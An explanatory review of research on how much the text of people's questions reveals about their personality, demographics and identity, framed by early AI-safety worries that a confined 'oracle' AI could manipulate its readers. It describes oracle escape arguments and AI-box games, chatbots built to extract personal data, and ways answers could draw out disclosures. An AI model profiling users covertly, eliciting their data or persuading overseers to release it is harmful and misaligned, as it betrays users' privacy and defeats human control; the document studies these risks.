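# Inferring a Questioner's Personality, Beliefs and Vulnerabilities from the Text of Their Questions

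## What does a system that only answers questions see of the people asking?

Author profiling is the inference of a writer's characteristics, such as age, occupation or personality, from text. Researchers have mostly applied it to essays, blogs and social media posts, where people write at some length and often about themselves. Many of the questions people ask AI systems are short and practical, but their topics, wording and assumptions still reveal something about the person asking. How much they reveal matters for privacy, and also for influence, because a system with information about its readers may be better able to sway them.

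Influence matters most for an AI that can only answer questions, because it affects the world only through its readers. AI safety researchers call such a system an oracle, and they were worrying about its influence on readers well before chatbots became common.

### The oracle and its early critics

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and notes that it covers machines ranging from one that answers any question to a specialist that can reply only yes, no or unknown on a single subject. The idea was attractive as a precaution because, if nobody knew how to give a superintelligent machine the right goals, people could at least seal it off, question it, and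 perhaps use its answers to design something safer.

Even a perfectly enclosed oracle has to give answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes such an enclosure and lists what a sufficiently skilled oracle might still do: manipulate its controllers socially, feign benevolence, blackmail or bribe them, or give answers whose side effects indirectly lead to its release. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* names three human weaknesses: people can fall into traps, be talked into granting access or favours (social engineering), or come to depend on the machine, which requires no ill will on its part. Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*, repeat the list and the judgement that oracles are nonetheless strictly safer than AIs that can act freely.

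The early case for this worry rested more on argument than on measurement. Yampolskiy collects several of the arguments in his 2012 paper. The philosopher David Chalmers held that any useful information people extract from a confined AI will affect them, which defeats the purpose of confining it. The writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over the years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. In the nearest thing to an experiment, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI against five people in turn, each acting as gatekeeper, and persuaded three of them to let him out using only a chat window. Five games are very few, and we can't tell from the results whether he won with arguments that would have persuaded anyone or by tailoring his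 case to each opponent. Even the 2017 paper on safe uses of oracles says that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers.

Chalmers's and Vinge's arguments do not require the oracle to know whom it is talking to, but *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 research post, explains why such knowledge would help. A single claim that the victim finds absurd can end a long deception, so a con artist needs a good idea of what the victim already believes. Honest teaching draws on the same knowledge, because an eight-year-old and a physics postgraduate need different explanations of gravity. A system has to learn people's preferences in order to serve them, but what it learns would be just as useful for manipulating those people.

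Some early safety proposals tried to limit this knowledge. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes resetting the oracle after every question so that it cannot carry out long-term social engineering. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a confinement protocol that he hoped might delay the harm.

Few AI products are pure oracles, since many also browse the web, run code and act for their users. But a person who types a question into a chat window and reads the reply is in much the position that these papers describe. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) looks at people who ask large language models subjective, personal questions, and compares the models with the oracles of earlier times. Those oracles answered ambiguously and left visitors to work out the meaning, and their replies did not depend on what the visitor was inclined to believe. A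 language model tends to fill in whatever an underspecified question leaves out, then commits to an answer that may reinforce the asker's leanings. The paper cites the resulting risks to people's autonomy as motivation but does not measure them. The filling-in matters here because a system that completes a question has to infer what this asker probably meant.

### What arrives with a question, and what does not

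A system might receive this invented question: "my landlord wont give back the deposit because i moved out in month 9, how do i make him pay without going to court". The dispute is over rented housing, so the asker is probably a tenant, though a tenant's friend or parent might write the same thing. The wording is informal, and the missing apostrophe and lower-case "i" could come from haste, a phone keyboard, habit or limited schooling, but one line isn't enough to tell which.

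The presuppositions, which a sentence takes for granted without asserting, reveal more. This sentence presupposes that the landlord owes the money and that there is some way to make him pay. If either assumption is legally wrong, the asker has unknowingly revealed a gap in their knowledge.

When someone asks several questions, their order also carries information. Someone who asks about deposits and then about emergency loans has linked the two, which neither question does alone. A follow-up also shows how the person took the last answer. If the tenant replies "but what if i never signed anything", the reply shows that there may be no written contract and which part of the answer the tenant took seriously. A pure oracle has hardly any other evidence of how its answers affect people.

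The text of a question leaves out a lot, however. It may not include a name, and the system can't see the asker's face or hear their voice, so it misses the hesitation or flush that a human swindler would watch for. The text also doesn't show the time of day, how long the asker paused or what they deleted. Without memory between sessions, the system can't link a new question to the same person's earlier ones. It also seldom learns whether its guesses about people are right, since people rarely confirm or correct a guess they haven't heard. A company that runs a chatbot can supply some of the missing information through account details, a clock or notes from earlier conversations. How much a system sees therefore depends on the product around it as well as on the model.

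### Four cases

The same ability to read people yields very different results depending on whose text the system has and who sees the reply.

At minimum, the system sees a single question, a line or two long, with no history. Its best guess about most of the asker's characteristics will then be close to what is typical of people who ask that kind of question.

A long history of one person's questions reveals far more than a single question does. Weak hints can add up over hundreds of questions, and the system can tell habitual errors from chance ones. It can also detect changes in the person's life, such as when someone who used to ask about recipes for four starts asking about cooking for one.

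An account shared by a family or an office has just as long a history, but the questions come from several people. A system that treats them as one person will build a profile that fits none of them, for example by combining a retired accountant's questions with a student's questions about homework. To avoid this, it must first work out which questions came from the same person, which is a separate task.

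Finally, one person may write the question and another may use the answer. An assistant asks on behalf of a manager, a daughter asks about her father's tablets and reads him the reply, or a civil servant pastes the answer into a briefing for a minister. Anything the system infers from the wording describes the questioner, so an answer fitted to the daughter's worries may not suit her father. The early oracle papers mostly describe a single controller or user who both asks and reads, but in an organisation the person with the power to act on an answer may not have written the question. The other party may also be an AI. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* raises the possibility that a larger AI system could exploit flaws in an oracle to manipulate the person using it.

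### How researchers score a guess about a writer

Most of the evidence on what text reveals about its writer comes from two research traditions, author profiling and stylometry. Author profiling is the attempt to infer what sort of person wrote a text. Stylometry is the measurement of writing style through such things as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of small words like "of" and "but". Scholars usually use it to work out which person wrote a text, such as an anonymous pamphlet.

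The standard measure of personality is the Big Five, which scores people on five dimensions rather than sorting them into types. The dimensions are openness (curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The scores usually come from a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves, so a program that "predicts personality" is usually built to predict those scores.

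Researchers commonly report how well a program predicts such scores as a correlation, written r, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an extraversion questionnaire, and a program that has read their writing gives them 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The program has swapped two neighbouring pairs, and r is 0.8. With an r of 0.3, and scores that follow the usual bell curve, a program comparing two random strangers would pick the more extraverted one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That improvement is useful to an advertiser with a million readers but is little help in understanding any one of them.

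Yes-or-no characteristics need other measures. Suppose 1,000 people ask a system questions, and 50 of them have recently lost a job. The base rate, the share of people who have the characteristic, is 5%. A program flags 80 people, of whom 40 have lost a job. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. It also correctly passes over 910 people, so it is right about 950 of the 1,000. That 95% accuracy is no better than the accuracy of a program that never flags anybody, which would also be right about 950.

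The program would be less precise in a place where only 10 people in 1,000 have lost a job. If it caught the same share of them and raised false alarms at the same rate, it would find 8 and wrongly flag about 42 others, so its precision would drop to 16%.

*Language Models Model Us* reports a test of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, on dating profiles written in 2012. The team gave the model about 300 words at a time and asked it for facts about each writer. It identified gender correctly 86% of the time, against 50% for always guessing the more common answer. It identified sexual orientation correctly 67% of the time, but guessing "straight" for everybody would have scored 93%. The model may still have identified some gay and bisexual writers, whom the constant guess always misses, but accuracy alone can't show whether it did. When asked whether a writer was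 over 30, it beat the constant guess by 66% to 53%, yet it was so confident in its wrong answers that its probabilities scored slightly worse than the plain population figures. When the team adjusted those probabilities to match how often the model had been right, the scores improved a great deal and the accuracy hardly changed.

### Why results on essays may not carry over to questions

Dating profiles are close to ideal material for this kind of test, because people write them to describe themselves. After the team removed profiles containing words that gave the answer away, the model's accuracy on gender was 90%. It fell to 80% when they switched to student essays on fixed topics. They had switched to check that the model had not simply seen the profiles in training, but they thought the change of subject might explain the whole drop. A question about a deposit or a spreadsheet formula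 is even less self-descriptive than those essays.

Length also matters. The team discarded profiles with fewer than 400 characters of text, which removed only about 1% of them. The same cutoff would have excluded the landlord question, which has fewer than 120 characters, and many other questions people ask.

The setting also differs. The same post separates "text authors", the writers of any text, from "users", the people addressing the model. Training a model to hold conversations may lead it to treat the current user differently from other authors, and it may then draw different conclusions from the same words. The populations differ too, since the people who joined one dating site in 2012 are not a sample of those who consult a chatbot at work. A shift in base rates alone can ruin a program's precision.

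In some ways, questions may reveal more. People ask a machine about symptoms, debts and marriages that they would leave out of a dating profile, and a long history may run to far more than 300 words. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-3.5, though opinions differ on how much a more intelligent system could infer from little evidence. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much of how the world operates from a very small amount of data, while Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, has argued that knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. But if ten thousand people type the same eight words, no amount of intelligence can tell them apart from that question alone. The most any reader can learn is what those people tend to have in common.

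## What personal facts can be inferred from one question, or from many?

Attribute inference means guessing a personal fact, such as someone's city or income, from text that does not state it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an example modelled on real Reddit posts, in which a commuter complains about a nasty junction: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". Though the comment names no place, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly placed the writer in Melbourne.

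### From a cue to a ranked guess

Guessing where the questioner lives starts with a cue, the phrase "hook turn". The guesser then needs to know that in a hook turn, a driver turning right waits on the left side of the road, and that Melbourne is the city best known for it. The last step is to rank the possibilities. Melbourne comes first, with a few other places some way below it, since cyclists make hook turns in other Australian cities. A tourist might also complain about Melbourne's junctions, but the word "commute" makes a tourist unlikely.

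The landlord question in the previous section has no cue as strong as this. If the tenant had written "bond" instead of "deposit", that would have pointed towards Australia or New Zealand, where "bond" is the usual term. People rarely notice such cues in their own writing, because the local word seems ordinary to them.

### What models recover from Reddit histories

Staab and his co-authors tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles. The profiles held 5,814 comments from 2012 to 2016, about eleven per person, all from forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. Members of the team read each profile and recorded what they could work out about the person's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to the models and asked for three guesses at each attribute, with the most likely first. GPT-4's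 first guess matched the team's label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 98%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% overall.

The team inferred the labels itself and didn't check them with the Reddit users. It scored GPT-4 only on labels that the labellers felt at least "quite certain" about, which left 1,066 out of a possible 4,160 (520 people times eight attributes), or about a quarter. So the 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when those readers had found enough evidence to judge. It doesn't show how well a model would do on the other three-quarters. On the other hand, the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web, while GPT-4 had only the comments. GPT-4 also did the work at about a hundredth of the cost.

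GPT-4 is now far behind current models, and later systems have automated more of the inference. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, which infers personal facts from someone's posts without users having to specify which attributes to look for. It divides the work among four language-model agents. A retriever fetches the posts, ten at a time. An extractor proposes personal facts, each with its evidence and a confidence score. A summariser merges duplicates and resolves contradictions, and a strategist decides what the others should do next.

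The team ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each, and it returned about 86 facts per person. It collected many of these facts rather than inferring them. In one illustration, a user discussing which car to buy mentions that a small two-seater wouldn't suit someone of his height, 6 feet 5. He states his height outright, but in a discussion where few people would think to look for it. The number of facts grew with the amount of text, from 28 per person among users with fewer than 300 comments to 99 among those with more than 800. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the facts and judged nearly all of them correct, but they had no independent record of who the users were to check against.

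It is less clear that AutoProfiler's four agents do better than one good prompt. Du and colleagues tested both on SynthPAI, a benchmark of comments that language models wrote in the roles of 300 invented people. AutoProfiler running on GPT-5 beat a single prompt on every attribute, including occupation, where it scored 97.5% against 78%. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on the same benchmark with GPT-4o and their own scoring rules. They found no advantage for AutoProfiler, which scored 88.3% against 88.7% for the single prompt.

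Khan's team also used real Reddit histories from 208 people who had given their age and sex in tags beside their usernames, so these labels are more reliable than a reader's guess. They first removed comments in which people stated these facts directly. AutoProfiler finished only 144 of the 208 cases and failed mostly on the longest histories. For the 143 people whom every method could handle, the single prompt was right about age and sex 94.8% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 result, although it covers only two attributes and people with hundreds of comments each.

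In the same paper, Khan and colleagues built a profiler that cites the posts behind each guess. It cited only about 3% of a typical user's history. A model given only those posts recovered the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for an equal number of posts chosen at random. The profiler got 85% right with the full history, so the cited posts carried much of the evidence but not all of it.

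When Du and colleagues replaced a tenth of each invented person's comments with other people's, AutoProfiler's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on every attribute. An occasional question from a visiting cousin who uses the same account would therefore probably do little to make a profile less accurate. The experiment did not cover the harder case of an account that four family members use equally.

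### Search histories and chat logs

Reddit users write for other people, often in forums about their own lives. Search engines hold a larger record of what people want to know, though each search is usually only a few keywords. In *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users*, Bi, Shokouhi and colleagues (2013) set out to infer age, gender, religion and political views from searches on Microsoft's Bing. Microsoft did not know its users' religion or politics, so the researchers had no searches labelled with those traits to train a program on.

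The researchers did have the Facebook data of about 457,000 American volunteers, including the pages they had "liked". To connect this data with Bing searches, the team searched Bing for the title of each liked page and sorted the top ten results into 219 topics, such as basketball or jewellery. They did the same with the real searches of Bing users. This gave volunteers and Bing users the same kind of profile, a list of how their interests were spread over the topics. The team could then train a program on the volunteers' profiles and apply it to the Bing users.

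They tested it on 133 million searches that 3.3 million signed-in users made during two weeks in October 2012, about 40 searches each. The paper reports accuracy as AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy. An AUC of 0.8 for gender means that, given a random woman and a random man, the program will rate the woman as more likely to be female 80% of the time. On searches, it scored 0.803 for gender and 0.735 for age, using only two weeks of topics and ignoring spelling and phrasing. Its scores on Facebook users themselves were only slightly higher, at 0.836 and 0.771.

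The evidence on religion and politics is much thinner. Bi and colleagues report AUCs of 0.758 for religion and 0.739 for politics, but these come from Facebook likes. They had no individual answers to check for searchers, so they added up the program's guesses by state and compared the totals with surveys. The correlation was 0.72 for political views. For religion, it ranged from 0.27 for the share of agnostics to 0.54 for the share of Jews.

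The program can be right about a state and still be wrong about many of the people in it. If everyone in a conservative state searches for hunting gear, including the liberals, the program will misjudge those liberals even though it gets the state right. The program's most noticeable error on politics was for Oregon, which leans liberal. The team attributed this partly to a surge of searches for "civil war", the name of a college football rivalry there.

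*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age bracket, gender and country. It provides the closest evidence so far on what an answering system with a long memory could infer. The researchers removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to infer the three facts from the remaining messages. Llama's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Language probably explains part of the result for country, since many Brazilians would have written in Portuguese and the filter didn't remove that clue.

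Llama's errors followed a pattern. It mistook half of the women for men. It misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as Americans or Britons, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. In 600 of the model's explanations, Zaman and Garimella found that it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. Its respectable average is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a Pakistani woman who writes software, whom it would be more likely to profile incorrectly.

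The study also compared chats with searches for the 212 Indian participants who shared their Google and YouTube histories. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations revealed more about age, education and voting preference.

### Confident guesses from a single neutral question

All of these systems had a history to work with, but in *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested what models infer from a single question. They gathered 212 everyday questions and filtered out any with explicit demographic markers. Typical examples are how to improve a credit score and what to know before going on a cruise. They instructed 18 language models to infer the asker's gender, race, economic status, location and education from each question. For each attribute, a model could choose between two values, such as urban or rural, or answer that it couldn't tell.

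GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed the asker's attributes almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models did not reliably guess less often than smaller ones. Some models avoided guessing only certain attributes. The largest Qwen2.5 model, for example, seldom guessed race or gender but assigned an education level in more than 95% of cases. When they guessed, most models described the asker as male, White, well-off, urban and well educated.

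The models also gave reasons for their guesses. In the paper's worked example, a model infers that the person asking about the cruise is a woman, because she is planning ahead, and White, because White people go on more cruises. This resembles the reasoning about the hook turn, but the evidence is far weaker. Nobody knew who would have asked these questions, so the test can't show how often the guesses were right. It shows how readily the models guessed when told to, but not whether they would guess without being told.

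A guess carries information about the asker only if a different sort of asker would have received a different guess. If a model outputs "urban" for all 212 questions, its guesses carry no information about the individual askers, even if each comes with its own explanation.

Guesses that vary with the topic may do a little better. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male" for 157 of the questions and "female" for 53. Across the models, guesses tended to be "male" for questions about software and "female" for questions about caring for others. If more women than men ask about caring, guessing "female" for those questions will beat chance, but only to the extent that the numbers of women and men asking them differ, however sure the model sounds.

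Panda and colleagues regard declining as the only correct response to a neutral question. Arguably, the model should instead give a probability close to the base rate, adjusted slightly for the topic. For example, someone who asks about cruises may be slightly more likely than average to be retired, and a system could reasonably say so. The test didn't allow such an answer, because it offered only two values for each attribute and an option to decline.

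### How cues add up

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a cue should change a guess. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because for every person who has the characteristic there are nine who don't. The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the cue appears among people with the characteristic than among people without it. The rule is then a multiplication:

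odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one in ten of a system's users is a schoolteacher, and that teachers are three times as likely as other people to ask how to mark essays quickly. When someone asks this, the odds that they are a teacher rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%, so they are still probably not a teacher. Later the same person asks how to quieten a noisy room, and then where to take thirty children for a day. If each of these questions also triples the odds, they rise to 9:9 and then 27:9, which are probabilities of 50% and 75%, though no single question is enough to show that the person is a teacher.

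Further questions can also lower the probability that the person is a teacher. If the person next asks about swapping night shifts, and teachers are only a third as likely as others to ask that, the probability drops back to 50%.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only when the cues are independent. Among teachers, someone who gives one cue must be no more likely than other teachers to give the next, and the same must hold among everyone else. Suppose someone asks three questions about the same pile of essays. Anyone marking those essays might ask all three, whether they are a teacher or a parent helping out at a school. The second and third questions repeat the first cue and have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that the person is a teacher stays at 25%. A system that counted the questions as separate evidence would put it at 75%, and if it guessed "teacher" in such cases,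 it would be wrong three times out of four.

Real histories contain both sorts of cue. People keep returning to the same job, illness or hobby, which may be why Zaman and Garimella found most of the signal for country and gender in the first 5% of a person's messages. But new subjects keep adding new facts, as the rise from 28 to 99 facts per person in the AutoProfiler test suggests. After a certain point, a longer history may broaden a profile more than it increases the certainty of any one item.

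One rare cue can be as informative as several common ones. Suppose one user in 200 lives in Melbourne, and people there are 1,000 times as likely as others to complain about waiting for a hook turn (both figures are invented). Such a complaint raises the odds that a user lives in Melbourne from 1:199 to 1,000:199, a probability of about 83%. Matching that would take six or seven independent cues, each three times as likely to come from a Melbourne resident as from anyone else. It is therefore hard to say how many questions it takes to reveal a given fact, because much depends on whether the person happens to write something unusual.

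The starting odds are the base rate, which differs between groups of users. In the search study, women made up 63% of the Facebook volunteers but 47% of the Bing users. Bi and colleagues corrected for this by keeping the learned links between topics and kinds of people, but replacing the Facebook proportions with Bing's. A company running a chatbot could do the same if it knew roughly who its users were. A sealed system with no information about its users would also have to guess the starting odds.

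### Chatbots that draw facts out

A conversational system can also influence what people write next. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested this in a randomised trial with 502 people. They built twelve chatbots by giving each of three open models four sets of hidden instructions. The first set produced an ordinary chatbot. The second made the chatbot keep asking for personal information, and the third made it deal with the user's request before asking. The fourth, which the researchers call reciprocal, added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. Each participant talked to one chatbot, on any subject they liked, and learned the real purpose of the study only afterwards.

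All three manipulative chatbot designs collected far more personal data than the ordinary chatbot, and more than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed some. In a supplementary comparison, only 24% of people disclosed anything on a form that asked for personal details in return for a more personalised chat. People disclosed their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health and income less often.

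The two blunter designs gathered the most information, but some of it was false. The researchers could check some answers against details that participants had already given the recruitment platform, and they confirmed 40 cases of invented information. Of these, 33 came from conversations with the two blunter designs, 4 from the reciprocal one and 3 from the ordinary chatbot. One participant said the conversation felt like an interrogation. The reciprocal chatbot collected less in total, but people trusted it about as much as the ordinary one and seldom lied to it, so it could well be more useful for building a profile. The participants were in a paid study, though, and may have tolerated more questions than someone seeking help with their own problem.

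A chatbot can learn a personal fact without asking for it. Staab and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with GPT-4 on both sides of the conversation. One copy played a friendly companion that secretly tried to find out where the user lived and the user's age and sex. The other played the user and was instructed not to reveal any of these. Over 224 runs with 20 invented users, the companion's first guess was right 59% of the time. For ethical reasons, the team did not test this on real people, who might be more or less careful than GPT-4.

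A system that may only answer questions could not copy the blunter designs, which depend on asking them, but it could still write answers that invite disclosure. If a tenant asked about the landlord and the deposit, the system might reply that the rules depend on the country, whether there was a written contract and how much notice the tenant gave. The tenant's next message would probably contain all three facts. A good lawyer would give the same reply, so someone reading the transcript could not tell whether the reply was meant to improve the advice or to build a profile of the tenant.

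An answer could also draw out personal facts in less innocent ways. It could include a wrong assumption, such as "since you are a student", which many people would correct. It could stop just short of what the person needs, so that they have to write back with more detail. It could also offer sympathy and a story about someone in the same position, as the reciprocal chatbot did. It is unknown how well any of these methods would work without a direct question. Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot also asked for personal information, so their trial can't separate the effect of sympathy from the effect of asking.

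One of the early oracle papers proposed resetting the system after every question, which would prevent it from combining facts from different questions over time. But a tenant who has just learned that the answer depends on the country, the contract and the notice period will probably include all three in the next question, so the system would still receive them together.

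## Can the text of questions show exactly who is asking?

Inferring that a questioner teaches at a school in Melbourne doesn't identify which teacher is asking. Researchers call the next step deanonymisation: linking anonymous text to a particular person or account. This step matters because a system that can name a questioner can combine what it infers from the question with information it already holds about that person, from earlier conversations or from its training data.

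Some methods identify people by how they write, such as their punctuation and favourite small words. Others rely on what people write about, such as a town, an employer or an unusual illness in the family. Many studies mix the two, and it is often hard to tell which one led to the identification.

### Identifying writers by style

The best-known early success concerns the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. Historians disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve of them. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often the two men used words such as "upon", "by" and "to". These function words hold sentences together and have little to do with the subject, so a writer tends to use them at a similar rate whatever the topic, mostly without noticing.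 In the essays known to be his, Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in every thousand words, while Madison hardly ever used it. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from each word's rate using Bayes' rule, and the odds favoured Madison for all twelve essays.

Later researchers also counted character n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n letters, spaces and punctuation marks. If n is 4, the words "wont give" in the landlord question contain "wont", "ont ", "nt g", "t gi", " giv" and "give". The first three reflect the missing apostrophe. Over a longer text, the counts reflect spelling, word endings, punctuation and function words. They also reflect the subject, because "land" and "lord" appear whenever somebody writes about a landlord.

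Both methods rely on counts, so they need enough text to count from. The landlord question has 24 words, and a writer who used "upon" as often as Hamilton did would use it about once in fourteen questions of that length.

With enough text, the methods work on very large groups. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues (2012), in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, tried to match anonymous posts to one of 100,000 bloggers. Their program chose the right blogger more than 20% of the time. When it gave only high-confidence answers, more than 80% of them were correct, but it identified only about half as many people.

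Language models can also measure style. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained eight small models, each on the books of a different author. Each model predicted new text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The team used this method to confirm that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which the publisher had credited to L. Frank Baum. But few people will ever ask a chatbot a book's worth of questions.

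### A tournament between anonymous texts

Mosteller and Wallace had essays with known authors to compare. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, start with one anonymous text and look for others by the same writer in a large pool of other anonymous texts. In their main test, a quick similarity search first reduces the pool to 2,000 texts. They shuffle these into groups of ten, and a language model picks the two texts in each group that most resemble the target in style. The chosen texts go into new groups, so the 2,000 candidates shrink to 400, then 80, then 16. The tournament runs five times with different groupings, so an unlucky grouping in one run doesn't permanently eliminate the right answer. Texts earn more points for surviving later rounds.

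Zhang and Zhang tried to find reviews written by the same person among 147,367 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Nine volunteers supplied 25 test cases from their own reviewing and reported which of the retrieved reviews were also theirs. The top five results included at least one of the volunteer's other reviews in 28% of cases, and the top 20 did in 44%. With random picks, the rates would have been 0.03% and 0.13%.

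The method scored even higher on two standard collections, one of posts by 1,500 bloggers and one of emails by 174 employees of the energy company Enron. Its top 20 matches included a text by the right person for 94% of the blog posts and 88% of the emails. These tests were easier, though. Each Enron employee had 49 other emails in the pool, so 20 random picks would have included one of them about 11% of the time.

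Accuracy falls as candidates are added, even when there are very few. With texts by two bloggers in the pool, the top-ranked text was by the right blogger 95% of the time, and with five bloggers this fell to 75%. For research papers, going from two candidates to five reduced accuracy from 93% to 60%.

It is unclear how much of this success came from style. Zhang and Zhang told the model to compare style, but it could read the whole text, and reviewers tend to review papers from their own area, so it could have matched reviews by topic. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) tested language models on newspaper articles chosen so that topic was misleading. Some pairs of articles were by one author on different topics, and the others were by different authors on the same topic. The models had to identify the pairs with a single author. When a quarter of the pairs had a single author, about 46%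 of the pairs GPT-4 Turbo picked were correct, compared with 25% expected by chance, and three of the other four models did no better than chance. Current models would probably do better, but the result suggests that the earlier models had relied heavily on topic.

### Recognising a writer from memory

Current models can sometimes name the writer of a single text, because their training data included so much of what people have published. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this without giving models web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

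Length and the number of candidates mattered here too. Fable named the author of 14% of stories with fewer than 500 words and 43% of those with more than 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. On a sample of 2,000 conference reviews, giving Fable a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. Accuracy could not have exceeded 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

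How much a person had already written in public made the largest difference. Fable identified 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there at all. It identified 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. Most people who ask a chatbot about a landlord have no such public record, so a model could not recognise them in this way, but it might well recognise a prominent researcher from one long message.

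Desai and colleagues also tested how much a paper's subject alone reveals about who wrote it, using 34 new papers on language technology. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, five keywords for each paper and asked for two researchers who work on that problem. One of the two was a co-author for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract instead of the keywords, this rose to 53%. When they gave the model the main text and asked who wrote it, it named a co-author for 76%. The main text also contains arguments, technical details and references to the authors' earlier work, so the last increase does not measure style alone.

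### Short prompts to chatbots

Reviews and stories are much longer than most questions. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used the opening prompts of conversations in WildChat, which are closer to ordinary questions. WildChat is a public collection of chats by people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. The median prompt had 98 characters, slightly fewer than the landlord question.

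Researchers took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users. In each round of testing, they trained a program on 16 prompts from each of about 830 users, then had it try to match new prompts to the users who wrote them. The best version was right 64% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. A version that used only ten measures of style, such as word length, punctuation and the share of nouns, was right 25% of the time.

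Most of the accuracy came from the words and word pairs people used, including words about the topic. Somebody who asks about the same video game twenty times is easy to recognise, whatever their style. Patel and colleagues do not describe removing near-identical prompts, so people who reuse a template may also have raised the score. After a program reworded every test prompt, their method still picked the right user 43% of the time, hundreds of times better than chance. This conflicts with their conclusion that a person's identity lies in surface wording and disappears when somebody rephrases the prompt. Either the rewording left many of the original words in place, or much of the identifying information came from the topic.

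Identification was more accurate with more prompts per person and fewer users to distinguish between. Using word choice alone, accuracy among all 1,034 users rose from 39% with five prompts per person to 62% with twenty. Among 100 users, it rose from 55% to 77%. Using style alone, accuracy reached 41% in the group of 100.

These figures have two weaknesses. First, WildChat tells users apart by a scrambled version of their internet address, so one "user" might be a whole office. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, warns that this method is far less reliable than logins. Second, the tests assumed that every prompt came from a known user. The program did much worse when it had to determine whether that was true. At the setting where the two error rates were equal, it accepted 38% of strangers and rejected 38% of known users.

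Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied a situation close to an oracle with a memory. People first talk to a chatbot under their own names, then switch to a service that hides who they are, and the company that runs the chatbot tries to match the new conversations to the old ones. The company could correctly match at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 software developers, but for at most about 10% of the several hundred or more WildChat users in each test.

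At the same setting, the method also wrongly matched at least one conversation for 10% of the people whose conversations were not already on record. If known and unknown users were equally common on WildChat, the company would misidentify about as many strangers as it correctly identified known users. The typical WildChat conversation contained only 45 words from the user, compared with 335 in a typical post from the 2012 blog study. The developers were easier to match, probably because there were fewer of them, each had more conversations on record, and many kept returning to the same project. The researchers had removed file paths, web addresses and project names, but two conversations about the same program will still resemble each other.

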